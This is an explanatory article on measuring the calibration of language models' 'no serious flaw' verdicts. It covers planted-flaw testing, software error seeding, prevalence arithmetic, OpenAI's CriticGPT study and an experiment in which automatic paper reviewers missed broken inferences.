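# Measuring the calibration of language models' claims that an argument has no serious flaw

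## What a "no serious flaw" verdict claims and how planted flaws test it

Language models now check arguments, proofs and draft papers for errors, and sometimes a model answers that it found no serious flaw. This no-flaw verdict is useful only to readers who know how often such verdicts are wrong. They can't learn that from the single text they asked about, because they don't know whether its argument is sound. Evaluators therefore plant flaws. They take a text they believe is sound, insert an error and record whether the model catches it. Repeating this over many texts gives a rate that they can compare with the model's stated confidence. The model is calibrated if the two agree, meaning that 90% of the texts it called 90% likely to be sound are sound.

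Here is a short argument with one planted flaw.

> Every bridge that passed last year's county inspection can carry a 20-tonne lorry. The Mill Lane bridge can carry a 20-tonne lorry. So the Mill Lane bridge passed last year's county inspection.

The evaluator started from a valid argument (every bridge that passed inspection can carry the lorry, Mill Lane passed, so Mill Lane can carry the lorry) and swapped its second premise with its conclusion. The new conclusion, that Mill Lane passed, doesn't follow, because a bridge that can carry the lorry may not have been inspected yet.

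A model that checks this argument can name the planted flaw, object only to something else, or report no serious flaw. Only the third answer is a no-flaw verdict. A model that objects to something else might say that a year-old inspection tells us little about the bridge today, which is true but has no bearing on whether the bridge passed.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 texts, each with a planted flaw. The model names the planted flaw in 45, objects only to something else in 15 and reports nothing serious in 40. Flaw recall, the share of known flaws that the model names, is 45%. The false no-flaw rate, the share of flawed texts in which the model reports nothing serious, is 40%. It excludes the 15 texts where the model missed the planted flaw but objected to something else, because those responses didn't assure the reader that the argument was fine. Recall is the right measure of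 how well the model finds flaws, but an evaluator who wants to know how far to trust its no-flaw verdicts should use the false no-flaw rate.

The gap can be much wider when a text contains several flaws. In a study of human peer review, researchers put nine major errors into each of three reports of medical trials and sent them to a journal's reviewers. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the reviewers found 2.6 of the nine on average, a recall of about 29%. They missed the other 71% of the errors, but that doesn't mean 71% of the reviewers called the paper clean. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in studies of this kind, no reviewer found every planted error and some found none.

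The evaluator also has to decide which part of a reply to read as the verdict. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a solvable version and a version that one changed value or assumption made impossible, and each reply had to end with a status, "solved" or "cannot solve". Across three recent models, 12 of the 90 replies to flawed problems failed to reject the problem. All 12 stated the flaw, but 11 of them then answered a corrected problem and still reported "solved". In one problem, a gauge reading showed the end of a beam moving down, although the other figures had it lifting off its bed. The model Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the rest, set it aside and marked the problem solved. A program that reads only the status would count this as a no-flaw verdict,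 although a person who read the whole reply would not. The models were asked to solve the problems and were not warned of possible flaws, so a direct request for criticism could well produce different results. When Yang and Wang retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and asked them to name and explain the defect, rejections rose significantly in three, so the rate of false no-flaw verdicts depends on the prompt as well as the model.

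### What the verdict says about the text

"I found none" describes a search, so it can be true when "there is none", which describes the text, is false. This happens often, because "a model cannot flag an error it does not perceive", as Koren (2026) writes in *Theorist Toolbox*, a draft about using language models for economic theory. McConnell (1997), in *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, describes a colleague who added several hundred lines of code to a program and compiled it without an error at the first attempt, because he had put the new lines inside a macro that deactivated them. When he moved them out, the usual errors appeared. The compiler's clean report was accurate for the code it had checked, which included none of the new lines.

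The evaluator should ask for the probability that the text has no serious flaw, because stated confidence can be checked against the facts only if it is about the text. If the prompt is "how sure are you?", the model's answer could be about its own search for flaws, the argument, or some blend of the two.

Almost every argument has something wrong with it, so the evaluator needs to define "serious" before counting anything. A workable rule is to correct the faulty passage with the smallest change that makes it true or valid, and then check whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the flaw is serious. In the bridge argument, the premises show at most that Mill Lane may have passed, so the conclusion no longer follows. If the evaluator had only misspelled the lane's name, correcting it would not affect the conclusion. When the flaw is a false premise, the evaluator replaces it with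 the truth and checks the conclusion again. For an argument that claims only to make its conclusion likely, "follows" has to mean that the premises support the conclusion about as strongly as the author claims, and people will sometimes disagree about whether they do.

Some tests can do better than a rule of thumb. Yang and Wang had two independent solvers show that each of their flawed problems described a physical impossibility. The peer-review researchers sorted their errors in advance, and *Keep calm and carry on* reports nine major and five minor ones.

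Changing what counts as a serious flaw after seeing the results can change the measured recall. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers planted flaws in 24 statistical models that predict patients' outcomes, and a language model looked for the flaws by sending queries to those models. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, a recall of 96%. All three misses were on the same flaw, a reversed effect that was the smallest of the planted reversals. Deciding afterwards that an error this small wasn't serious would raise recall to 100%.

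A planted change can also turn out not to be a flaw. Software testers call an altered program that behaves exactly like the original an equivalent mutant, and *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, points out that no general procedure can identify them all. An evaluator who unknowingly plants such a harmless change in an argument will mark a correct no-flaw verdict as a failure. Clean controls, the supposedly sound texts that evaluators mix in with the flawed ones, may contain real flaws that nobody has noticed, and a critic who reports one will be wrongly marked as raising a false alarm. The sample program in the same chapter had a real fault that was discovered only while the chapter's authors were using it as their example, though one of them had used the program regularly and believed it was correct.

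### Where the method comes from

Programmers were planting errors in code half a century before anyone asked a language model for criticism. Gerald Weinberg called the practice "bebugging" in a 1970 book on the psychology of programming. He wanted it mainly for training and motivation, because programmers look harder when they know that the code contains planted errors. He took the idea from SAGE, an American air-defence system that put artificial aircraft on radar screens to keep its operators awake and measure how well they were watching.

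Harlan Mills of IBM turned the practice into a method of estimation in 1972, as Pfleeger (1998) recounts in *Software Quality*. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, traces the arithmetic, which is older than computing, to the way biologists count fish. They mark some, release them, and see what share of a later catch carries the mark.

Plant 20 bugs in a program and hand it to testers who don't know where the bugs are. Say they find 15 of the 20, along with 30 bugs that nobody planted. They have found three quarters of the planted bugs. If they have also found three quarters of the natural ones, then 30 is three quarters of the total:

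original bugs ≈ 20 × 30 / 15 = 40

So about 10 natural bugs are still in the program. With numbers this small, finding one more or one fewer planted bug changes the estimate a lot. If the testers had found 14 of the planted bugs, the estimate would be 13 remaining natural bugs, and if they had found 16, it would be 7 or 8.

The estimate is right only if planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose the natural bugs in this program are half as easy to find as the planted ones. Then the 30 found are three eighths of the total, so the program started with 80 and 50 remain, rather than the 10 the formula gave. *Fault-Based Testing* compares the mistake to estimating the number of trout in a lake by tagging chub. A biologist could tag some trout instead, but a tester has no equivalent, because a natural fault that somebody has found is no longer an unknown fault.

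Studies of software give mixed evidence on the assumption that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a trial with 408 Pascal programs, each with one planted error. Planted and original errors were about equally hard to locate overall, but errors of the same type differed widely in difficulty, and occasionally a planted error corrected an original one. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared a program that had 38 real faults with seven programs in which engineers had planted faults by hand. On average, 14% of the available test cases detected a given real fault, but only 3.5% detected a given hand-planted one. Faults that software had generated mechanically, by swapping an operator or deleting a statement, were about as easy to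 detect as the real ones in the one program where the two could be compared.

The hand-planted faults were hard to detect because the people who built that collection had discarded faults that too many test cases caught. So the direction of the error depends on who picks the flaws and how, which matters for tests like that of CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic of computer code, where people inserted the bugs. Andrews and colleagues also had just one program with real faults, and they measured detection by test cases rather than by readers. There is some reason to expect that natural flaws in prose are harder for a language model to find than planted ones, because an author has usually reread the text and removed the mistakes that were easy to see. Planted flaws haven't been filtered this way unless the evaluator removes the easy ones.

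### Why the same verdict can be right in one set and wrong in another

In the software literature, the closest equivalent to a no-flaw verdict is a test that finds every planted bug and no others. Pfleeger gives a formula for how confident a tester can be after such a result. If the tester plants ten bugs and finds all ten but no natural ones, the confidence that the program is free of faults is 10/11, or 91%. To claim 98%, the tester must plant 49 bugs and find them all.

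One way to derive the 10/11 is to imagine that the program contains one natural bug, as easy to find as the ten planted ones. If the testers find the eleven bugs in random order, there is a 1 in 11 chance that the natural one comes last and is still undiscovered when all ten planted bugs have been found. The test would therefore expose a lone natural bug ten times out of eleven. Pfleeger takes this as the probability that the software has no faults, but that probability also depends on how many programs were flawed to begin with, and the calculation only covers how often a flawed program would pass.

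That missing quantity is the prevalence, the share of texts in a set that contain a serious flaw. Call it π. Let s be the false no-flaw rate and c the share of sound texts that the model clears, meaning that it correctly reports no serious flaw in them. Out of all the texts, a fraction πs are flawed and cleared anyway, and a fraction (1 − π)c are sound and cleared. A person holding a no-flaw verdict is looking at one of these two groups, so the chance that the text is flawed after all is

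P(flawed | none reported) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)c)

If the model from the start of this section, with s = 0.4, clears 70 of 100 clean controls and raises false alarms on the other 30, then c = 0.7. The table applies the formula with these values to sets of 1,000 texts.

| Prevalence (π) | Flawed texts cleared | Sound texts cleared | Cleared texts that are flawed | Cleared texts that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
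| 0.1 | 40 | 630 | 6% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 350 | 36% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 320 | 140 | 70% | 30% |

Suppose the model states 90% confidence every time it reports no serious flaw. In the set where one text in ten is flawed, it is slightly underconfident, since 94% of the texts it clears are sound. It is overconfident by 26 percentage points in the half-flawed set and by 60 in the last set, even though its error rates are the same in all three. For 90% to be accurate in the half-flawed set, with c still at 0.7, the model would have to cut its false no-flaw rate from 40% to about 8%.

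In Pfleeger's example, s is 1/11, and c is 1 because testers can't find a real bug in a program that has none. If 80% of programs arrive with one bug, the same formula gives a program that passes a 73% chance of being fault-free, well below 91%.

The formula also shows why a test without clean controls can't measure calibration. If every text contains a planted flaw, π is 1, every no-flaw verdict is wrong and the only calibrated confidence is zero. We also can't judge s without c. Yang and Wang report that the open-weights model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the 30 impossible problems and 14 of the 30 sound ones, each time citing only the difficulty of computing by hand. It accepted the other 20 impossible problems and 16 sound ones, so a problem it accepted was, if anything, slightly more likely to be impossible than one picked at random. The difference may be chance with so few problems,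 but the model's acceptance was no evidence that a problem was sound.

A model can also be calibrated without being able to tell sound texts from flawed ones. If half the texts in a set are flawed, a model that gives every text a 50% chance of being sound is calibrated, but its answers don't help identify the flawed ones. Evaluators therefore add scoring rules that reward a model for telling the two apart.

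An evaluator can measure s and c on a test set and then combine them with the prevalence of serious flaws in the texts a user actually has, which may be low for textbook proofs and high for first drafts. This assumes that s and c are the same for both sets of texts, and they may not be. A set of texts that many careful readers have already checked should contain fewer serious flaws, which makes a no-flaw verdict safer. But the remaining flaws are the ones those readers missed, and the model may miss them too.

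## CriticGPT and the bugs that people inserted

In 2024 OpenAI trained a language model, CriticGPT, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and tested it on bugs that people had planted. CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 family, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models catch, but the study is still the fullest early example of this kind of test. OpenAI's researchers worked out how to get subtle bugs, how to score a critique against them and how to balance missed bugs against false alarms. They measured recall carefully, but the version of CriticGPT behind their main results couldn't return a no-flaw verdict.

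### Judging that a flaw exists and naming it

CriticGPT had a predecessor. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to criticise such summaries. They split criticism into two tasks. One was a yes-or-no question, which they called critiqueability: does the summary contain any flaws? The other was to write a critique. For the yes-or-no question they didn't have the model pick a word. They read off the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No" and computed

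critiqueability score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

One minus this score is a probability that the summary has no flaw, so it is an early measure similar to stated confidence. It covers flaws of any size, and its meaning depends on the labels that the model learned from. Paid labellers read summaries and wrote critiques of them, and a critique was required whenever the labeller rated the summary below 7 out of 7. Saunders and colleagues treated a summary as free of flaws if and only if the labeller wrote no critique, so a "No" in the training data means that one person found nothing to object to.

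People find more flaws when they can see a model's critiques. In a separate experiment, labellers working alone found something to criticise in 54% of model-written summaries, and labellers who also saw a model's critiques found something in 78%. Some of the extra objections were trivial, but the critiques also helped labellers find flaws that people had deliberately hidden in summaries they wrote. Labellers found these flaws 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's help. A model trained on unaided labellers' judgments learns to predict whether a labeller would object, and a labeller can easily miss a flaw.

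To get a critique, Saunders and colleagues began the model's answer with "Yes", so it had to object even to a perfect summary. One randomly chosen summary, about Mike Pompeo's view of human rights, had a critiqueability score of 0.51. The model's five different critiques of it were all about the word "principals". A labeller accepted the three that asked for "principles" and rejected the two that proposed adding a letter. Someone who read only the critiques would not know that the model had put the chance of a flaw at about a half.

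The researchers then asked whether a model that can tell that a summary is flawed can also name the flaw. They had a model write two summaries in answer to the same question and chose between them in two ways. The first was to take the summary with the lower critiqueability score. The second was to have the model criticise both summaries, have a person judge whether each critique was valid and how severe it was, and use those judgments to choose the better summary. If choosing by score gives better summaries than choosing by critiques, the model has information about flaws that its critiques leave out.

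The score picked better than the critiques for summaries and for a logic puzzle in which the model had to find values that satisfy a formula. The critiques did better for adding numbers and for a reading-comprehension test. The critiques had an advantage in every task, because a person checked them or, in the artificial tasks, a program that had the right answer did. For summaries, the gap was about the same in small and large models. In *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI took the gap to mean that the models can detect some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

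A less interesting explanation may account for part of the gap. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a labeller's writing style and have learned that this labeller's answers tend to be weak. It would then be right about the summary without being able to name a particular flaw. Under either explanation, a model can fail to name a flaw and still assign a high probability that there is one, so an evaluator should record both the critique and the probability. The comparison doesn't test calibration, because it ranks two answers to the same question, and a model could rank them perfectly with scores that are all far too high.

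### How contractors planted the bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to code and changed how the critic was trained. The earlier models had learned to imitate critiques that people wrote. For CriticGPT, contractors rated critiques, a reward model learned to predict the ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Almost all the code came from replies in ChatGPT's training data that were at least half Python by line count.

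A contractor took one of these replies and edited the code to add a subtle bug. In the researchers' example, a function returns a list of n separate empty lists. The contractor changes it to repeat the same empty list n times, so anything added to one shows up in all of them. The contractor also described the bug in writing, as if they had come across it in a code review. They then ran a critic model on the code three times and were supposed to keep trying trickier bugs until the critic missed one in at least one of the three samples. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs still became noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find.

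Raters then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They answered a set of questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did the critique point out the known bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one fake problem, meaning a bug that isn't there?
- How concise was it, and how good was it overall?

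The first question measures flaw recall. The second, which McAleese and colleagues call comprehensiveness, is harder to answer because the rater has to know about every severe problem in the code. Raters agreed much more often on the first question. They also agreed more on which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a planted bug than when they judged critiques of ordinary low-rated code. Higher agreement is a strong practical reason to plant flaws. The researchers also trained critics without any planted bugs. These critics were much worse, and the researchers suspect that the noisier ratings were the cause.

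Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the same kind of code, which they could run, and took about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. A rater may prefer a critique for its style or for another problem it found, so this figure doesn't measure how often the models caught the inserted bugs.

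The rule about three samples also changes what recall measures, because it removes mostly easy bugs. If a critic catches each easy bug 90% of the time and each hard one 30% of the time, it catches 60% of an equal mix. A bug is excluded only if the critic catches it in all three samples, which happens to 73% of the easy bugs (0.9³) and 3% of the hard ones (0.3³). The remaining bugs are about 22% easy and 78% hard, and the critic catches only 43% of them.

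A second critic that catches every bug 60% of the time, whether easy or hard, would still catch 60% of the qualifying bugs. It would now look 17 percentage points better than the first critic, although the two were equally good on the bugs that the contractors first wrote. The miss rate on bugs selected in this way therefore depends partly on which critic was used to select them. OpenAI's contractors checked many of their bugs against ChatGPT and many others against an early version of CriticGPT, so the selection probably lowered the measured recall of both.

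Someone who plants flaws in arguments could select them with one model and test a different one. This only partly solves the problem, because the same flaws may be hard for both models. It would also help to keep the flaws that failed the check and report recall with and without them.

### Bugs that someone had already caught

McAleese and colleagues also used a second test set of natural bugs, taken from programming tasks in which a person had given ChatGPT's answer a low rating and pointed out a clear problem. On average, these bugs were less severe than the inserted ones and easier for people to find, as one would expect given that people had already found them.

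The two sets are skewed in opposite directions. Inserted bugs were included partly because a critic had missed them, and detected bugs because a person had noticed them. Neither set includes natural bugs that nobody has noticed, which are the ones that make a no-flaw verdict dangerous. Those bugs could be harder to find than the bugs in either set, so recall on them need not fall between the recall figures for the two sets.

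Most of CriticGPT's training data came from the same tampering procedure as the inserted test bugs. The basic version of CriticGPT did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on detected ones, and McAleese and colleagues say that it had learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. On detected bugs, its critiques could even be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. However, ChatGPT had more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount, CriticGPT was both more accurate in its claims and more comprehensive on detected bugs. Training on planted bugs therefore made a better critic, but testing it on more bugs of the same kind would overstate its ability. The same would apply to a model trained on planted fallacies, so its developers should test it on errors from another source before they rely on its no-flaw verdicts.

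The code was also short and self-contained, and each bug the contractors planted was confined to one place. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), real mistakes sometimes run through many parts of an answer. Flaws in arguments are often spread out in this way. For example, an author may use "free" to mean "not coerced" in one premise and "not caused" in another, though neither premise is wrong by itself. An evaluator who plants errors by editing single sentences will rarely produce this kind of flaw.

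Missing context is a related difficulty. Trębacz (2025), one of CriticGPT's developers, gave a talk about OpenAI's later code reviewer, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. She reported that a reviewer with access to the whole repository does significantly better than one that sees only the changed lines. A model that gets one section of a long paper, without the definitions it relies on, is in a similar position to the reviewer that sees only the changes.

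### Searching for longer critiques

After training, CriticGPT tended to write short critiques that were usually right but left bugs out. Each critique consists of passages quoted from the code, called highlights, each followed by a comment. To catch more bugs, OpenAI used a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which makes the model write more comments and then selects among the results.

1. Start the critique with the characters that open a highlight, so that the model has to quote something from the code. Sample four continuations.
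2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the marker that ends each of them, along with the last paragraph if it has no highlight. Open a new highlight in each and sample four continuations of both, which gives eight longer critiques.
4. Keep the best two and extend them in the same way, until there have been four rounds in all.
5. From all the critiques in all four rounds, choose the one with the highest value of

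reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

The first round produces 4 critiques and the other three produce 8 each, so the search chooses among 28.

The length modifier sets how much each highlight adds to a critique's total score. Suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward score of 2.0, and another has four highlights and a reward score of 1.4. The first has the higher total with a modifier of 0.1 (2.2 against 1.8), but the second does with a modifier of 0.5 (3.4 against 3.0). McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave critiques with two, three, four and five highlights on average. Unless they say otherwise, "CriticGPT" in their results means the setting that averaged four.

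A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or an invented bug, so the search has to balance the two. The researchers also found that models that invented bugs more often caught more of the real ones. Raising the length modifier moves CriticGPT along this trade-off without retraining. The researchers say they don't know which setting would be best for people who use the critiques to rate ChatGPT's answers.

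Contractors also received CriticGPT's comments as a first draft of their own review. They often deleted comments and less often added any. Their reviews had fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's own, but were no more comprehensive. People seem to have been fairly good at removing the critic's false alarms, but to have done little about the bugs it missed. If so, they would help least when the critic reports nothing, because they could then correct it only by adding a comment.

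A critic can catch many more bugs without its no-flaw verdicts becoming much more reliable, if it also clears far fewer sound programs. For example, a cautious critic might clear 40% of flawed programs and 90% of sound ones, while an aggressive critic clears 20% of flawed programs and 50% of sound ones. If half the programs are flawed, then 31% of the programs the cautious critic clears are flawed (0.4 / 1.3), compared with 29% for the aggressive critic (0.2 / 0.7).

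OpenAI seems to have since become more cautious about flagging problems. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a software company's summary of OpenAI's work, states that OpenAI tuned its later code reviewer for precision over recall so that false alarms wouldn't erode developers' trust. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Trębacz reported that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. Both figures mostly describe the comments the reviewer makes. Measuring how often it misses a serious bug requires looking for bugs in the code it passed.

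### What a critic that must object can't show

When CriticGPT uses the search, it has to open a highlight before it writes anything else, so it can't return a no-flaw verdict. Whenever it missed an inserted bug, it had objected to something else. Its false no-flaw rate and the share of sound programs it cleared were both zero because of how the search works. The study therefore measures missed bugs, and an evaluator can't use its miss rate to estimate how often a no-flaw verdict would be wrong. A critic that misses 30% of the bugs when it has to write four comments might report nothing on most of the programs whose bugs it missed, or on hardly any of them, if it were allowed to write no comments.

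McAleese and colleagues also trained separate models, called discriminators, which came closer to stating a confidence that the code was sound. A discriminator reads a piece of code and gives a probability that it is good. The researchers tested the discriminators on telling tampered code from untampered code, in equal numbers. Small models struggled and larger ones did better. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug around 54% of the time.

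This is the reverse of what Saunders and colleagues found with summaries, where the scores contained information that the critiques lacked. Evaluators should ask for both a critique and a probability that the text is sound, even when one of them suggests there are no flaws. Some of the discriminators' apparent mistakes may also have been correct judgments, since ChatGPT's untampered code, like any clean control, can have bugs of its own.

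One smaller experiment had both natural bugs and usable controls. The researchers collected pairs of ChatGPT's solutions to programming contest problems, with one solution in each pair that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the solution that passed, without running either. Critiques from an early critic, without the search, didn't help them significantly. The researchers suspect this was because they sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique for each solution, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs that turned up.

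Pairs like these would suit a test of no-flaw verdicts well. An evaluator could show a critic each solution separately, allow it to report no flaws, and measure how often it does so for the failing programs and for the passing ones. Most arguments have no test suite, so the evaluator would need another way to establish that the arguments used as controls are sound.

### The audit of answers rated "flawless"

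To check human no-flaw verdicts, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI took a large subset of the ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't about code. The basic version of CriticGPT, without the forced search, wrote one critique of each answer and was allowed to report that it found no problem. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly poorly.

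The two percentages have different denominators. The 24% is a share of the answers in which the critic reported a problem, but McAleese and colleagues don't describe the replication as limited to those answers. If the critic reported a problem in half of the "flawless" answers, the confirmed problems would amount to 12% of the full set. If it reported one in a quarter of them, the figure would be 6%, the same as the second contractor found without a critique. The critic may have helped people see problems they would have overlooked, or it may mainly have picked out the answers worth a second look. Either would be useful, but the audit can't distinguish between these effects.

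Some of the 24% may also be mistaken. The contractors read the critique before they judged the answer, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a problem that the model invented. In their experiment with hidden flaws, Saunders and colleagues checked for this by asking the people who had written the misleading summaries whether the labellers' critiques were valid. The writers accepted 73% of the critiques from labellers working alone and 71% of those from labellers with the model's help, so the model's suggestions hadn't led the labellers to make many more invalid objections. OpenAI couldn't check the "flawless" answers this way because they had no such writers.

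The contractors didn't review the answers in which the critic reported no problem, so their reviews don't show how far to trust its no-flaw verdicts. Reviewing a random sample of those answers would. Suppose that 6% of all the "flawless" answers are in fact seriously flawed. If 5% of the answers that the critic cleared are seriously flawed too, its verdict adds almost nothing to the first annotator's rating. If only 1% are, the verdict removes most of the remaining risk. A few hundred cleared answers would be enough to tell 1% from 6%, but telling 5% from 6% would take thousands.

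## Automatic reviews of the same paper with and without a broken inference

Language models that write peer reviews usually criticize both sound and fatally flawed papers, because review forms ask for weaknesses. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the complaints alone whether the model noticed a fatal error. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) compared models' reviews of the same paper as published and with a step in its reasoning broken. Breaking the reasoning did not significantly change the reviews from any of the 12 systems they tested. The study appeared in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2026, but its models date from 2025 or earlier.

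### How a finding depends on the results

Dycke and Gurevych divide an empirical paper into four layers. The method produces results, the authors draw conclusions from them, and a finding sums up the conclusions as the paper's contribution. A finding is sound if and only if all its conclusions are sound and together support it. A conclusion is sound if and only if its results are sound and together support it. A result is sound if and only if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it.

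The definition counts only the conclusions and results that a finding needs, so one broken inference makes the finding unsound. Suppose a paper claims that a training method improves arithmetic in both small and large models. If the experiments show no gain for large models, the finding is unsound, even though the conclusion about small models holds.

Judging a method takes knowledge of the field, but a careful reader can check the other links mostly from the paper itself. Dycke and Gurevych broke only those other links, which makes their test more relevant to arguments in general, where a reader often has the premises and the conclusion and has to decide whether the premises support the conclusion.

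### Damaging edits and harmless ones

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted each paper's layers, broke a link under the most important finding it could use, and rewrote the passages affected. It made up to three damaged versions of each paper, with one kind of damage in each. These are the researchers' own examples:

| Link that the edit breaks | Original | Damaged version |
|---|---|---|
| From conclusions to finding | Spoken-LLM, a speech model, outperforms text-only baselines and earlier speech models | Spoken-LLM outperforms all existing models |
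| From results to conclusion | MFT, a training method, raises accuracy on a set of school maths problems by 5% | MFT raises accuracy by 5%, and an even greater gain of 7% was observed |
| From a changed result to conclusion | ChatGPT has a consistency score of 0.907 | ChatGPT has a consistency score of 0.807 |

For findings, the model could also present a correlation as causal, swap cause and effect, or drop a condition. For conclusions, it invented an experimental result. For results, it negated or weakened the evidence and left the conclusion unchanged.

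Not all of these flaws are clearly serious. Some reviewers would treat "outperforms all existing models" as ordinary exaggeration, and a consistency score of 0.807 might still support a more modest version of the authors' conclusion.

For comparison, another model made four kinds of harmless edit: switching sentences between active and passive voice, swapping American and British spelling, adding small language mistakes, and changing the layout by adding spaces and moving tables and captions to the end. These edits are deliberate counterparts of equivalent mutants, the code changes that software testers try to avoid because they don't affect a program's behavior. One of the researchers checked ten examples of each kind and found that none changed the meaning.

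The final set had 133 accepted papers from artificial intelligence and language-processing conferences, with 391 damaged versions and 540 harmlessly edited ones. On average, the harmless edits changed slightly more text than the damaging ones, so the harmless versions didn't have the advantage of smaller edits.

Three postgraduate researchers checked a sample of 92 damaged versions. They judged that 90% of the edits harmed the paper's soundness, 91% were plausible and 79% changed no more than necessary. If a tenth of the edits did no harm, the average effect would shrink by about a tenth, which is too little to explain the null result. However, the checkers often disagreed about whether an edit harmed soundness, with an agreement score of 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Edits that inserted the word "significant" were one source of disagreement.

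The checkers also saw the edits highlighted. Their judgments show that most of the flaws were real, but not that a person reading the paper normally would notice them. Dycke and Gurevych didn't ask people to review the damaged papers, so the study can't show whether they would have done better than the automatic reviewers.

### Comparing paired reviews

Dycke and Gurevych measured three things in each review: the number of soundness-related aspects of the paper that it discussed, the share of its assertions that were positive, and its overall score. For each measure they computed

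change = value for the edited paper − value for the original

They averaged the changes separately over the damaged versions and the harmless ones to estimate the average treatment effect of each kind of edit. If a reviewer detects the damage, its reviews of the damaged versions should discuss soundness more, be less positive and give lower scores. Its reviews of the harmless versions should stay about the same.

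Suppose a harsh reviewer gives a paper 4 out of 10, the harmless version 4 and the damaged version 3, while a lenient reviewer gives them 8, 8 and 7. Both reviewers lowered their score by one point for the damaged version, but someone who saw only the reviews of that version might think the harsh reviewer was better at spotting flaws. Taking the difference between scores removes the effect of each reviewer's general tendency to criticise and of any weaknesses the paper already had.

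The score for the original paper cancels as well when the two changes are compared:

(damaged − original) − (harmless − original) = damaged − harmless

The final comparison is therefore between two edited versions of the same paper. That matters because the reviews changed a great deal after any edit. Dycke and Gurevych matched the assertions in reviews of original and harmlessly edited papers, and computed the share of all distinct assertions that appeared in both reviews. This share ranged from 27% for DeepReviewer, a model trained on peer reviews, to 57% for GPT-4o-mini with a generic prompt. These figures are rough because a model did the matching and was right about 78% of the time. Still, an evaluator who compared only the original and damaged versions could easily mistake the effect of rewording a paper for the detection of a flaw.

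### No significant effect in 12 systems

Nine of the 12 systems were general-purpose models with a review prompt. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Microsoft's Phi-4 each ran with a generic prompt and with one that included the conference's reviewing guidelines. GPT-4.1 ran with the generic prompt only. The other three were TreeReviewer, which breaks a review into a tree of questions, and two systems trained on peer reviews, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer.

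Three measures for each system gave 36 comparisons between damaging and harmless edits. None was significant after correction for the number of tests. The closest to significance was the share of positive assertions from the smaller DeepSeek model with the generic prompt, which had a p-value of 0.011 before correction and 0.068 after.

Dycke and Gurevych give no confidence intervals for the effects. They do give an effect size: the gap between the damaged and harmless averages, divided by the standard deviation for harmless edits and averaged over the three measures. It ranged from 0.018 for DeepSeek-V3 with the generic prompt to 0.126 for Reviewer2. This effect size ignores the direction of the gap, so it would be above zero even if the damage had no effect. With 391 damaged and 540 harmless versions, and treating the reviews as independent, the standard error of a gap on one measure is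 about

√(1/391 + 1/540) ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Chance alone would then produce an average gap of about 0.05, close to what most of the systems showed. A 95% interval would extend about 0.13 either way, so the study is good evidence against large average effects but not against small ones.

To check that their measures could register a detected flaw, the researchers built an artificial reviewer, the "oracle". It paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper and, for damaged versions, added a comment about the planted flaw and lowered the score. Its effect size was 1.702, and the difference was significant on all three measures. But 96% of the oracle's assertions stayed the same after a harmless edit, which made its extra comment much easier to detect than one in a real system's review, where half of the content changes anyway.

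### How a null average can hide detections

Suppose a model's reviews mention the planted flaw in one out of ten damaged papers, and each mention adds one soundness comment. The average number of soundness comments then rises by 0.1. If harmless edits alone make the number per paper vary with a standard deviation of 2, the rise is 0.05 standard deviations, no larger than chance would produce. If the reviews mentioned the flaw in every damaged paper, the average would rise by 0.5 standard deviations, which the test would almost certainly detect.

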